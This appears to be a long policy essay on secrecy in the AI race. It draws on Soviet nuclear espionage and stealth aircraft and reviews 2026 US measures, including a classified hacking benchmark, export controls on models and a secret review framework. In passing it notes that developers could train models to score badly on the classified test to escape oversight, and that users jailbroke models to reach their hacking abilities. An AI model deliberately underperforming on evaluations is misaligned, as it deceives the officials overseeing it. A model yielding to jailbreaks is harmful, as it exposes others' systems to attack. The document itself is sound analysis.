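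In the toy example's terms, the spies had been reducing *W*, the work remaining, for years before *v*, the Soviet speed, rose much. Premise 2 is therefore too simple, because a rival's intelligence service can know about a lead while the country's leader does not believe in it or has more urgent worries. The Chinese government could find out what American laboratories are doing, as Kokotajlo predicts, without changing its budget. The parallel is imperfect because China is not fighting for its survival and could act on a secret report much sooner than Stalin did.

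The American government published its official account of the bomb project, the Smyth report, on 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima. Rivals already knew the bomb existed, so the report could not alarm them further, and the only question was how much the details would help them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought a single approved account would stop journalists and former employees from revealing more damaging information. The report left out the most technical secrets, but his critics worried that even an outline would save a rival time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks the critics were "more right than wrong."

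The Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. They could not use the stolen documents this way because Beria let so few people see them. A published outline can therefore help a rival that already has better information but restricts access to it.

How much time the spying saved is uncertain. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it. Soviet scientists also found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year on the first reactor. This was one of the largest time savings that anyone involved estimated, and it did not come from spying.

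The United States in turn had very little information about the Soviet bomb in the late 1940s, and Holloway (1996) notes that estimates of when the Soviets would have one differed widely. A closed country can evidently hide how far a large nuclear programme has progressed, even if it cannot hide that it is trying to build a bomb.

### Stealth aircraft

After the war, the United States developed many weapons in secret. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, distinguishes three ways to run such a programme:

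| Model | When the public learns of it | Purpose of the timing | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard programme | At the start | Usually none; it follows normal procedure | B-1 bomber |
| Classified programme | Often years later | To delay the rival's response | F-117 stealth aircraft |
| Selective disclosure | When it suits the owner | To provoke a response | Missile-defence tests of 1983 and 1984 |

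The missile-defence tests show how far selective disclosure can go. After three failures, an interceptor hit its target in June 1984, but officials had illuminated the target to make it easier to find. They were also running a deception programme meant to make the Soviet Union spend money on its own defences.

Mahnken's main case of a classified programme is stealth, the design of aircraft that radar can barely detect. *Aviation Week* reported in June 1975, within a year of the first studies, that the Pentagon was funding such research. In August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the new technology "alters the military balance significantly." The F-117 entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988. Before then, a toy company had sold a model of a supposed "F-19" stealth fighter, which looked little like the real aircraft.

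The Soviet Union thus knew for more than a decade that the United States was working on stealth, but did not know enough to defeat it. In 1985 American intelligence judged that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable for at least ten more years. By 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

Mahnken credits the security measures with delaying countermeasures, but they were probably not the only cause of the delay. The 1985 estimate attributed the Soviet weakness to poor sensors, the huge cost of replacing existing defences, a lack of good test ranges and a slow development process. Better information would not have fixed any of these quickly. The security also added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost of the B-2 stealth bomber, and a Hughes engineer still sold the Soviets information about its radar.

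Keeping the details secret did not prevent Soviet alarm. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviets raised their air-defence budget by 8 percent a year. Some of that increase may have been a reaction to the B-1, which the United States was then building openly, and the Soviets had always spent heavily on air defence. But American planners wanted them to spend more, because money spent on radar was not available for attacking NATO.

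An AI developer would seldom want to provoke a rival laboratory into spending more. The rival has no harmless equivalent of air defence to spend the money on, and what it spends on chips and researchers helps it catch up. Mahnken himself doubts that provoking expensive competition would work against China as it did against the much weaker Soviet economy.

### When states reveal a secret capability

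States often have to choose between using a secret weapon to impress people and keeping it effective. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives examples.

In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the Americans took years to recover some of what they lost. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul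 of their communications.

The United States compromised on stealth technology by letting the Soviets learn that it worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes the general point that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding the technical data.

Most AI models work just as well after a rival hears about them, unlike the submarine-tracking system. But a model's list of flaws in other people's software loses its value once the owners patch the flaws. By Green and Long's reasoning, a developer should guard the list much more closely than the news that its model can find such flaws.

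A rival that sees a new technology may copy it as well as develop countermeasures. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's article. For example, the Soviet Union built new defences against the B-1, but also built the Tu-160, a bomber whose development the B-1 influenced. Copying is the more serious concern for AI, because a rival can do little to stop a company's model from writing good code, but it can try to build one that writes equally good code.

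### What outsiders can see of an AI project

The Manhattan Project hid the purpose of a production site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that housed about 75,000 workers. A modern developer could not hide a site of that size from commercial satellites. Mahnken lists these satellites, along with amateur observers and phone cameras, among the reasons concealment is getting harder. Much of what an AI developer needs is large or expensive enough for outsiders to notice.

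| Sign | What outsiders can learn | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Roughly how many chips a site can hold | Whether the chips train new models or serve customers |
| Power supply | An upper limit on the computing at a site | How well the developer uses it |
| Chip orders | How much a company is spending | Which project gets the chips |
| Hiring | What skills the developer wants | What its staff have achieved |
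| Staff who stop publishing | That they may have something to protect | What it is |
| Guarded sites | That the developer fears spies | Whether it is ahead |

The physical signs are the most reliable, at least for single sites such as the Huawei data centre that Epoch AI studied. Adding up a whole country's computing power is harder, since a company can rent chips abroad or spread them over many small sites. Construction also gives early warning, because a developer may keep quiet about a model until its release but has to build or rent somewhere to train it long before then.

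Signs that depend on people's behaviour are more ambiguous. Flerov learned something from the missing papers because physicists normally published. AI developers now keep so many of their methods secret that silence is normal. If a laboratory would stay silent 80 percent of the time without a breakthrough and 90 percent of the time with one, silence should raise a rival's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 20 percent to only 22 percent. It would be much more informative if a team that had published every month suddenly stopped. Guards and closed-off offices are also ambiguous, because a company that is behind can fear thieves too.

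Training methods and internal test results leave nothing for a satellite to photograph, so a rival has to steal them, hear about them from staff or wait for the developer to publish. The basic facts may leak quickly, though. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026), some reports suggested that a successor to Anthropic's Mythos finished training in late June 2026. If they were right, the existence of that undisclosed model had leaked within weeks. Even a false leak can prompt a laboratory to race, as OpenAI's response to the Navier–Stokes rumour shows.

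The earlier formula for effective compute gives a rough idea of how much uncertainty the hidden facts leave. Suppose that a rival knows how many chips the leader has. It doesn't know whether half of them or all of them work on new models, which is a factor of 2. Nor does it know whether the leader's algorithms are the same as its own or a year better, which is a factor of 3. Together these make a factor of 6, so the leader could be ahead by

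12 × ln(6) / ln(15) ≈ 8 months

more than the rival's lowest estimate. Half of the chips and equal algorithms would give the lowest estimate, and all of the chips and better algorithms the highest. The rival can tell that it is in a race with a much richer competitor, but it can't tell from the outside whether it is a little behind or most of a year further back.

Premise 2 therefore holds only in part. A developer probably cannot hide an enormous effort, but it may be able to hide for a while how well the effort is going. If the size of the investment is what alarms a rival, keeping test scores secret will do little to prevent that alarm.

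### How far ahead undisclosed models are

Estimates differ on how long "a while" is. In April 2025, Kokotajlo guessed three to nine months. The America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the Trump administration, puts undisclosed models "about two months ahead of the public frontier" as of early 2026, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure.

The estimates are not directly comparable because Kokotajlo's is a delay before an announcement, while the Institute's is a difference in capability between the best internal models and the best public ones. In the Institute's example, OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. During those months, rivals couldn't use o3 or start distilling it, but they knew it existed. GPT-4 is a better example of an undisclosed model, and the seven months between the end of its training and its launch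 are within Kokotajlo's range.

The two estimates don't show that the gap shrank between 2025 and 2026. The Institute thinks it is probably widening, because companies now give selected partners access to some models before the public. But these restricted releases don't all hide a lead. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, for example, was very public.

A delay of a few months is worth less to the leader than it may appear. Take again a rival that is 12 months behind and doubles its speed when it learns of the lead. If it learns after *d* months, it has 12 − *d* months of work left and does it in half the time, so it catches up after

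*d* + (12 − *d*) / 2 = 6 + *d* / 2 months

| How long the lead stays hidden | Months until the rival catches up | Months saved by secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6 | 0 |
| 2 months | 7 | 1 |
| 3 months | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 months | 10.5 | 4.5 |

Secrecy saves one month if the Institute's estimate is treated as a delay. It saves four and a half months at the top of Kokotajlo's range, which could matter in a close race. Both figures depend on the rival suspecting nothing until the announcement.

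That assumption is hard to defend when undisclosed models are, as the Institute writes, "universal in the industry." A rival that knows this can assume the leader is a few months ahead of whatever it has announced. If the rival assumes three months, the leader's silence hides six months of a nine-month gap but none of a three-month gap. This kind of secrecy therefore mainly helps a developer that is further ahead than people expect.

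For a developer that is less far ahead, silence can do harm. Mahnken observes that a state known for hiding weapons and then unveiling them may gain a reputation for having more in reserve, which he regards as an advantage because it may make an enemy cautious. In an AI race, that reputation might instead make a rival spend more in response to a model that does not exist. This is the most plausible way for premise 4 to fail, because the rival only needs to assume the worst about what it can't see, without noticing anything unusual as Flerov did.

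Such a developer would do better to reveal its real position, but others may not believe it. A demonstration can prove that the developer has a capability, but not that it has nothing better on its servers.

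## Proposals to classify or lock down AI labs

Since 2024, several people and organisations have urged the American government to impose much tighter secrecy on AI laboratories, and in 2026 the government began to impose some. Most of their reasons concern foreign states stealing or misusing AI, and none concerns the risk of alarming rivals. One or two of the government's measures would still hide part of the American lead, while the calls for a national project would draw attention to it.

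### The legal tools

The government has four main legal tools for keeping technical information secret. None was designed for a private AI laboratory.

Classification restricts information to people who have a security clearance and need to know it. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. A company's own research therefore can't be classified unless the company does it for the government. The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Classification is the best tool for hiding a whole programme, and the government used it to hide the F-117 stealth aircraft.

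Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which matters to laboratories with many foreign researchers. The rules generally don't cover information that a company has published. A developer can still announce how good its model is, even if the rules keep the model itself away from foreigners.

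The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. In 1978 the office imposed such an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had tried to patent a cipher device, but withdrew it within months after academics protested. The law applies only to inventions that someone tries to patent, so it doesn't cover a training method that an AI laboratory keeps to itself.

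Nuclear data comes under a stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 made information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, whoever that person works for. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. Congress would have to pass a new law to extend the rule to AI. That law would be hard to write because a method that makes training cheaper helps a customer-service chatbot as much as a cyber weapon.

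All four tools can protect technical details, but only classification is much use for hiding a lead. A company that wants to hide its own lead doesn't need a law, because it can say nothing. A government needs these powers mainly when a company would rather talk, publish or sell.

### Aschenbrenner's lockdown

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for locking down AI laboratories in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. He argued that laboratories were about to give China the model weights and algorithmic insights it would need to catch up.

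He thought protecting insights was more urgent than protecting weights. He estimated that stealing insights would help China as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. Weights would matter most once a model could do AI research by itself, because a thief could then use thousands of copies to work on the next model. He also wanted to keep weights from Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists.

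His remedies resemble the top of RAND's scale of security levels. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks, whether they trained new models or ran finished ones. A company could hardly sell a model in the usual way from machines cut off from the internet, so the best models would probably disappear from the market.

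Aschenbrenner expected companies to resist because a laboratory that accepted a 10 percent slowdown alone would fall behind its competitors. The country would still gain if they all accepted it, since keeping 90 percent of America's speed is better than having everything stolen. This comparison exaggerates the loss from theft, because thieves seldom get everything and a rival short of chips can't use all of what it gets, but the argument still holds with his less extreme numbers. He feared that theft would shrink a lead of one or two years to one or two months, a loss of at least ten months, whereas a 10 percent slowdown lasting two years would set the country back 2.4 months.

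Aschenbrenner thought that China had room to speed up. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", he wrote, and so had not begun its most extreme spying. He expected that to change within a few years and concluded that laboratories should improve their security first. Someone worried about alarming China would instead want laboratories to avoid prompting the change. He also made his argument in a public essay that described AGI as the most powerful weapon ever created. His reason for a lockdown is therefore to prevent theft, although one this strict would also hide the laboratories' progress.

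He predicted that without better security, the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Two years later, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described new Chinese models as "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". That roughly fits the prediction, but distillation and original Chinese research would have produced the same result.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

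In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and asked the Defense Department to give their supplies its highest priority rating.

The recommendation was about money and speed, although its name suggests secrecy. It did not call for hiding anything, either to prevent theft or to avoid alarming rivals. Publishing it also worked against keeping China calm, because a Chinese official who wanted to know whether the United States was racing could find the answer in a report to Congress.

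### *America's Superintelligence Project*

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) sets out what securing such a programme would involve. The Harris brothers, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former spies and special forces operators.

They want secrecy to prevent theft and sabotage. They consider all the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" and argue that until this changes the United States has no lead to lose. Most of their evidence is the judgements of unnamed people, which makes it hard to check. The break-ins of 2026 make their general claim that security is weak more believable, but don't show that China has got into every laboratory.

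A special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of a $2 billion data centre, and the site's security lead thought that getting it running again would take at least six months. Harris and Harris blacked out the details at their sources' request. This secrecy doesn't exactly fit either the aim of preventing theft or that of not alarming rivals, since knowing how to wreck a data centre doesn't help a rival build a model. However, they point out that a developer whose secure site is destroyed may have to move its work somewhere easier to steal from.

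Harris and Harris do not propose hiding a national superintelligence project's progress from China. Everyone they asked agreed that such a project would use too much energy to conceal. Intelligence specialists thought that spreading it over several sites wouldn't help, because the connections between the sites would be too easy to attack. Harris and Harris therefore expect China to know about the project from the start, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort.

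They are less consistent about how much faster China could go. In the same conclusion, they write that it is "not clear" the CCP could push much harder than it already does. If it couldn't, the project would cause little acceleration and sabotage would be the main danger. If they are right that China would speed up, that is a real drawback of the project, which they accept because they think China is in the race anyway.

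They also want the United States to be as open as possible about who controls the project. They think public, democratic oversight would attract allies and make a Chinese project look less trustworthy by comparison. The technical work would still be secret.

Harris and Harris come closer to concealment in two passages. They recommend keeping information about major decisions within a small group to prevent damaging leaks, and they favour remote sites partly because town records and freedom-of-information requests can reveal details that matter for security. Either precaution might also hide how well the project was going, but they justify both as security. They don't suggest misleading China about American progress anywhere in the unredacted text, though they blacked out much of their discussion of how to delay China's programme.

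One of their scenarios gives a reason to hide progress that they don't discuss. In it, China watches until an American laboratory is close to superintelligence, then steals what it needs, sabotages the laboratory and has its own companies finish the work. Because China would have to know when to strike, hiding how close the laboratory was could help even if Chinese researchers were already working as hard as they could.

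Harris and Harris also complain that the laboratories keep too much from Washington. American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies, so the Chinese government may know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does. Harris and Harris want officials to be able to talk directly to researchers, with legal protection for those who report problems.

### The classified benchmark

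On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries".

The order required agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Officials may share the results with developers "as appropriate".

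The order doesn't explain why the process should be classified, but there are good reasons to hide the test. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if it wanted to avoid government attention. Foreign hackers might also learn from the questions which weaknesses the NSA knows about. These reasons would apply even if no rival ever stole or feared an American model, so the secrecy mainly keeps the test useful.

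The scores are different because they would show a rival how far ahead a model was. Keeping them secret could avoid alarming rivals, though not for long if the model was about to go on sale. In the earlier toy example, hiding a 12-month lead for one extra month saves the leader only half a month.

### Government evaluations that no longer appear

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tested AI models and published some of the results. On 10 June, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop releasing public reports on advanced models. Testing would continue, but the results would stay inside the government. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Value The Markets) attributed the instruction to Sean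 Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Both outlets are small, so the report warrants some caution.

If the account of this measure is accurate, the measure comes closest in effect to secrecy against alarm. An evaluation measures how capable a model is and usually reveals little about how to build one. In September 2025, for example, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, and news of that kind might spur a rival.

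But the only reason reported is "national security", which could mean several things. Criminals might learn which model to use from a report on a model's hacking skills, and how to get around its safeguards from a report on those. The effect alone doesn't establish that the aim was to keep China calm, and the measure would be a poor way to do that because the companies publish test scores themselves.

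### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it could not give foreigners access to its two most powerful public models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with weaker abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. According to the America First Policy Institute, which relied partly on a reportedly leaked copy of the letter, the ban covered everyone outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic's own staff. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all users.

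Lutnick had reportedly learned that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get them to ignore their safeguards, and so use their hacking abilities. Officials also worried that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use them. On 26 June, the department said there had been progress on these problems and let selected partners and their foreign employees use both models. Four days later it lifted the controls on Fable, and those on Mythos ended soon afterwards.

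This is secrecy against theft in the broad sense used here, because it kept rivals from using a model. It also prevented distillation while it lasted. It did much less against hackers, because the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers and an export licence requirement doesn't stop a spy who can break into them. The department may have reduced the danger from insiders by cutting off foreign staff, but this also stopped some of Anthropic's researchers from using their own company's best public models.

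The controls could only have made alarm worse. Anthropic had already published Mythos's abilities, and now the US government had publicly treated the model as too dangerous for any foreigner to use, which gave Beijing very strong evidence that the lead was real.

OpenAI had a similar but quieter experience with GPT-5.6, and the public again learned about a model before being able to use it. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it previewed the model to a small group of partners on 26 June. The government approved a broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

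### The unpublished framework

Besides the benchmark, Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework through which developers could show their models to the government. Developers could ask whether a model was covered, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order required protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It described the benchmark, but not the framework, as classified.

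A White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August and that talks with industry had begun, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The White House then decided to show the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

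Some of the contents leaked almost immediately. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan's source said the framework didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Nolan also reported that the government wanted to review models close to launch, and would hold them in high-security environments during the review, log access in detail and limit access by the developer's own employees.

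The White House has said little in defence of the secrecy. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) recorded two arguments for it, national security and the fact that the framework is still evolving. The nonprofit Protect Democracy obtained a fuller answer by suing for the documents on 1 September, a case it describes in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the list:

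| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to laboratories naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

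The government's case is most convincing for the messages. Trusted partners get powerful models before anyone else, so a thief could use a list of them to choose which companies to attack, and some will have weaker security than the laboratories. The government itself says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, and withholding them for either reason is secrecy against theft.

A defender could make a similar argument for withholding parts of the framework. Details of how officials store a company's model would help someone who wanted to steal it, and knowing the precise threshold would help a developer stay just below it. These are reasons to black out some passages, but the government maintains that it cannot release any part of the seven pages.

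Its legal grounds are also a little odd. The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified, so the government is now treating the framework as classified. Company employees would ordinarily need clearances to read it, which is awkward for voluntary rules. The exemption for internal deliberation mainly protects advice given before a decision, yet the White House said in August that the framework was complete. Calling the framework an evolving document helps reconcile that statement with the exemption, but agencies often publish rules and revise them later.

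Critics come from both parties. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, according to Semafor. Their objections fall under several headings:

- **Safety.** Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead that letter, compared the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. Without the rules, nobody outside can tell whether a model that passed the review met a demanding standard.
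- **Favouritism.** The Center for American Progress warned that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's release to help another.
- **Competition.** Smaller laboratories told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Companies that build open models didn't know whether they could submit them at all.
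- **Allies.** As late as October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed among the unknowns whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Center for American Progress also argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but the government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days later, and OpenAI then agreed to limit its launch. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". The records don't establish whether it is voluntary. The only record the government cited for its legal authority is the draft executive order, which it is withholding.

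Critics can overstate what the secrecy conceals. Reed Albergotti agreed in a Semafor column that secret tests inspire little confidence, but he thought the government had little to hide yet because it was still working out how to evaluate AI. If he is right, embarrassment may explain the silence as well as strategy does. Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid input from outside researchers. It quoted Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, calling the decision "baffling".

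Keeping the framework secret would make little sense as a way to avoid alarming China, because a rival could learn almost nothing from a description of a procedure about how far ahead any particular model is. Protecting models from theft would justify hiding the partners' names and the storage arrangements. Neither reason justifies hiding which kinds of model the rules cover, who makes the decisions or how a company can object.

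### Telling the government about undisclosed models

The America First Policy Institute thinks the June measures missed the models that matter most. The export controls named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so foreign employees could have kept using a better successor that Anthropic had not announced. Executive Order 14409 has a similar gap because it ties government access to a planned release. A company that never releases a model, such as Safe Superintelligence so far, can keep its models hidden from the government.

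The Institute offers three ways to close the gap:

1. Interpret the voluntary framework to include undisclosed models.
2. Require leading companies to give agencies access to each new model that matches or beats their previous best on the classified benchmark.
3. Have companies report regularly, perhaps every month, on their best undisclosed models, including test scores, computing power and security weaknesses.

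If Nolan's account of the framework is right, the White House did not choose the first option, since it asked for models close to launch.

The plan would have companies disclose more to the government, but no more to the public or foreign rivals. One of the Institute's reasons is that a state that stole an undisclosed model could attack American systems with a better model than their defenders had. Reporting would not prevent the theft, but it would let the defenders prepare. The Institute also argues that officials should know what American companies can do, and that unvetted employees might misuse the models.

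Its plan would also create new things to steal. Under the second option, several agencies would have access to each company's best model. Under the third, a government office would keep an up-to-date list of every leading laboratory's progress and weak points. That list would be very useful to a spy and would show China exactly how far behind it was. Aschenbrenner wants the government to take over the laboratories' security, but he mentions that foreign hackers once stole 22 million of its security-clearance files. The third option would be safer if companies reported their scores and their security weaknesses separately.

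### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs had told the government that their models had found weaknesses in encryption. *The New York Times* first reported the request, and Digg relayed the story in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

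The two companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they were restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Restricting the findings guards against theft, and a pause would go further by leaving less to steal. Neither could avoid alarming rivals, since the weaknesses were already public. The NSA may have had another interest. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and a weakness is more useful for spying while few people know about it. None of the reports give this as its motive.

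The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If foreign researchers are likely to find the same weaknesses within months, a pause loses time defenders could have spent replacing the encryption. If foreign researchers are years behind, a pause does less harm, though defenders would still need research to know which systems to replace first.

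### The proposals sorted by reason

The last column gives the reason that each kind of secrecy would actually serve, which is sometimes different from the stated one.

| Proposal or measure | What it keeps secret | Stated reason | Reason it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking down the labs (2024) | Weights and insights | Theft | Theft |
| Manhattan Project for AGI (2024) | Nothing specified | None for secrecy | Neither |
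| National superintelligence project (2025) | Weights, insights and weak points of data centres | Theft and sabotage | Theft |
| Classified benchmark (June 2026) | Test questions, threshold and scores | None given | Mostly neither; hiding scores could avoid alarm |
| End to public CAISI reports (June 2026, reported) | Test results | National security | Alarm in effect; motive unknown |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Use of the models | Misuse by foreign states | Theft |
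| Unpublished framework (August 2026) | Rules for reviewing models | National security; still evolving | Mostly neither; storage details, theft |
| Names of trusted partners (2026) | Who gets early access | National security; confidential customer lists | Theft |
| Reporting undisclosed models (2026) | Nothing new; it informs the government | Official awareness, theft and misuse by insiders | Neither, though it helps defenders prepare for theft |
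| Limits on cryptography findings (December 2026) | Methods for breaking encryption | Preventing new attacks | Theft |

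## Where the two reasons call for different policies towards a rival

Suppose a laboratory has just trained a model that its nearest rival, working at its normal pace, would need 12 months to match. Nobody outside the laboratory has seen the model. The laboratory has to decide how well to guard it and how much to say about it.

### Four postures

A guarded and announced laboratory publishes its test scores but protects its weights and methods, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview. A guarded and quiet laboratory also hides what it has built, as the Pentagon did with the F-117. An unguarded and quiet laboratory says nothing but can't keep spies out, which was roughly the Manhattan Project's position towards Moscow. An open laboratory lets anyone download its model and explains how it was made. Chinese developers have come closest to this, and The Next Web describes them as "flooding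 the world with downloadable models".

The numbers from the earlier examples allow a rough comparison. A rival that learns of the lead needs 9 months on average instead of 12, and its chance of finding out is 90 percent if the laboratory announces the lead and 60 percent if the laboratory keeps quiet. Suppose that weak security gives the rival a 60 percent chance of stealing insights that halve its remaining work, and that good security cuts this chance to 10 percent. A rival that steals the insights also learns of the lead, so it needs 4.5 months on average, half of 9.

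| Posture | Chance of theft | Chance that the rival learns of the lead | Average months to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded and announced | 10% | 91% | 8.8 |
| Guarded and quiet | 10% | 64% | 9.6 |
| Unguarded and quiet | 60% | 84% | 6.8 |
| Open | No need to steal | 100% | Close to 0 |

In this example, good security lets a laboratory that stays quiet about its lead keep it for almost 3 months longer. Staying quiet adds less than 1 month if the laboratory is already secure. An unsecured laboratory would keep its lead for 6.4 months after announcing it, and silence would add only 0.4 months because thieves usually find out about the lead anyway.

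Whether a guarded laboratory does better to stay quiet about its lead or announce it depends on how the rival reacts to discovering a secret. If the rival always doubled its speed after discovering a secret lead, the guarded and quiet laboratory would keep its lead for only 7.9 months and would do better to announce it.

A developer that releases its model openly gives up its lead, but it also removes one motive to race, because rivals that already have the model don't need to race to match it. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who felt forced into a "cruel arms race", also wrote that frontier AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it that way, according to Zhang. Rivals may still worry about the developer's next model, however, and criminals can download the open one too.

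### Decisions that pull in opposite directions

A laboratory that decides to be guarded still has many smaller choices to make. The table shows what it would do if it cared only about preventing theft, or only about not alarming rivals.

| Decision | If only theft mattered | If only alarm mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening sites | Harden everything | Build nothing that looks unusual |
| Publishing research | Stop at once | Carry on as before |
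| Releasing the model | Limit who can query it | Avoid a dramatic announcement |
| Export controls | Block foreign access | Never single out a model |
| Length of secrecy | Until the secret is obsolete | Until the rival can no longer respond in time |
| False signals | Plant decoy methods | Understate progress |

**Hardening.** In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because the rival may attack if it expects to be unable to stop the project later. This advice applies much more to a bunker than to access controls on a file of model weights. Most of RAND's measures are invisible from outside, so the laboratory can start with encryption, compartmented access and staff vetting. It can also routinely build the visible measures into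 every new site, so that they don't appear just after a breakthrough.

Flerov drew his conclusion from a sudden change in what physicists published. A laboratory can avoid such a change by setting a fixed publication delay long before it has a breakthrough to hide. If it always publishes six months late, a breakthrough won't interrupt its flow of papers for at least six months, and even then it can withhold the sensitive paper and keep publishing others.

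**Release.** Selling access to a model lets rivals distil it and shows them how advanced the laboratory is, so preventing theft and avoiding alarm are both reasons to delay. A restricted release like that of Mythos prevents most distillation, but it can frighten a rival more than a normal launch would. The Next Web cited an assessment in which Mythos wrote working exploit code on its first attempt more than 83 percent of the time. A Chinese official could read that figure but couldn't use the model to look for weaknesses in China's own systems.

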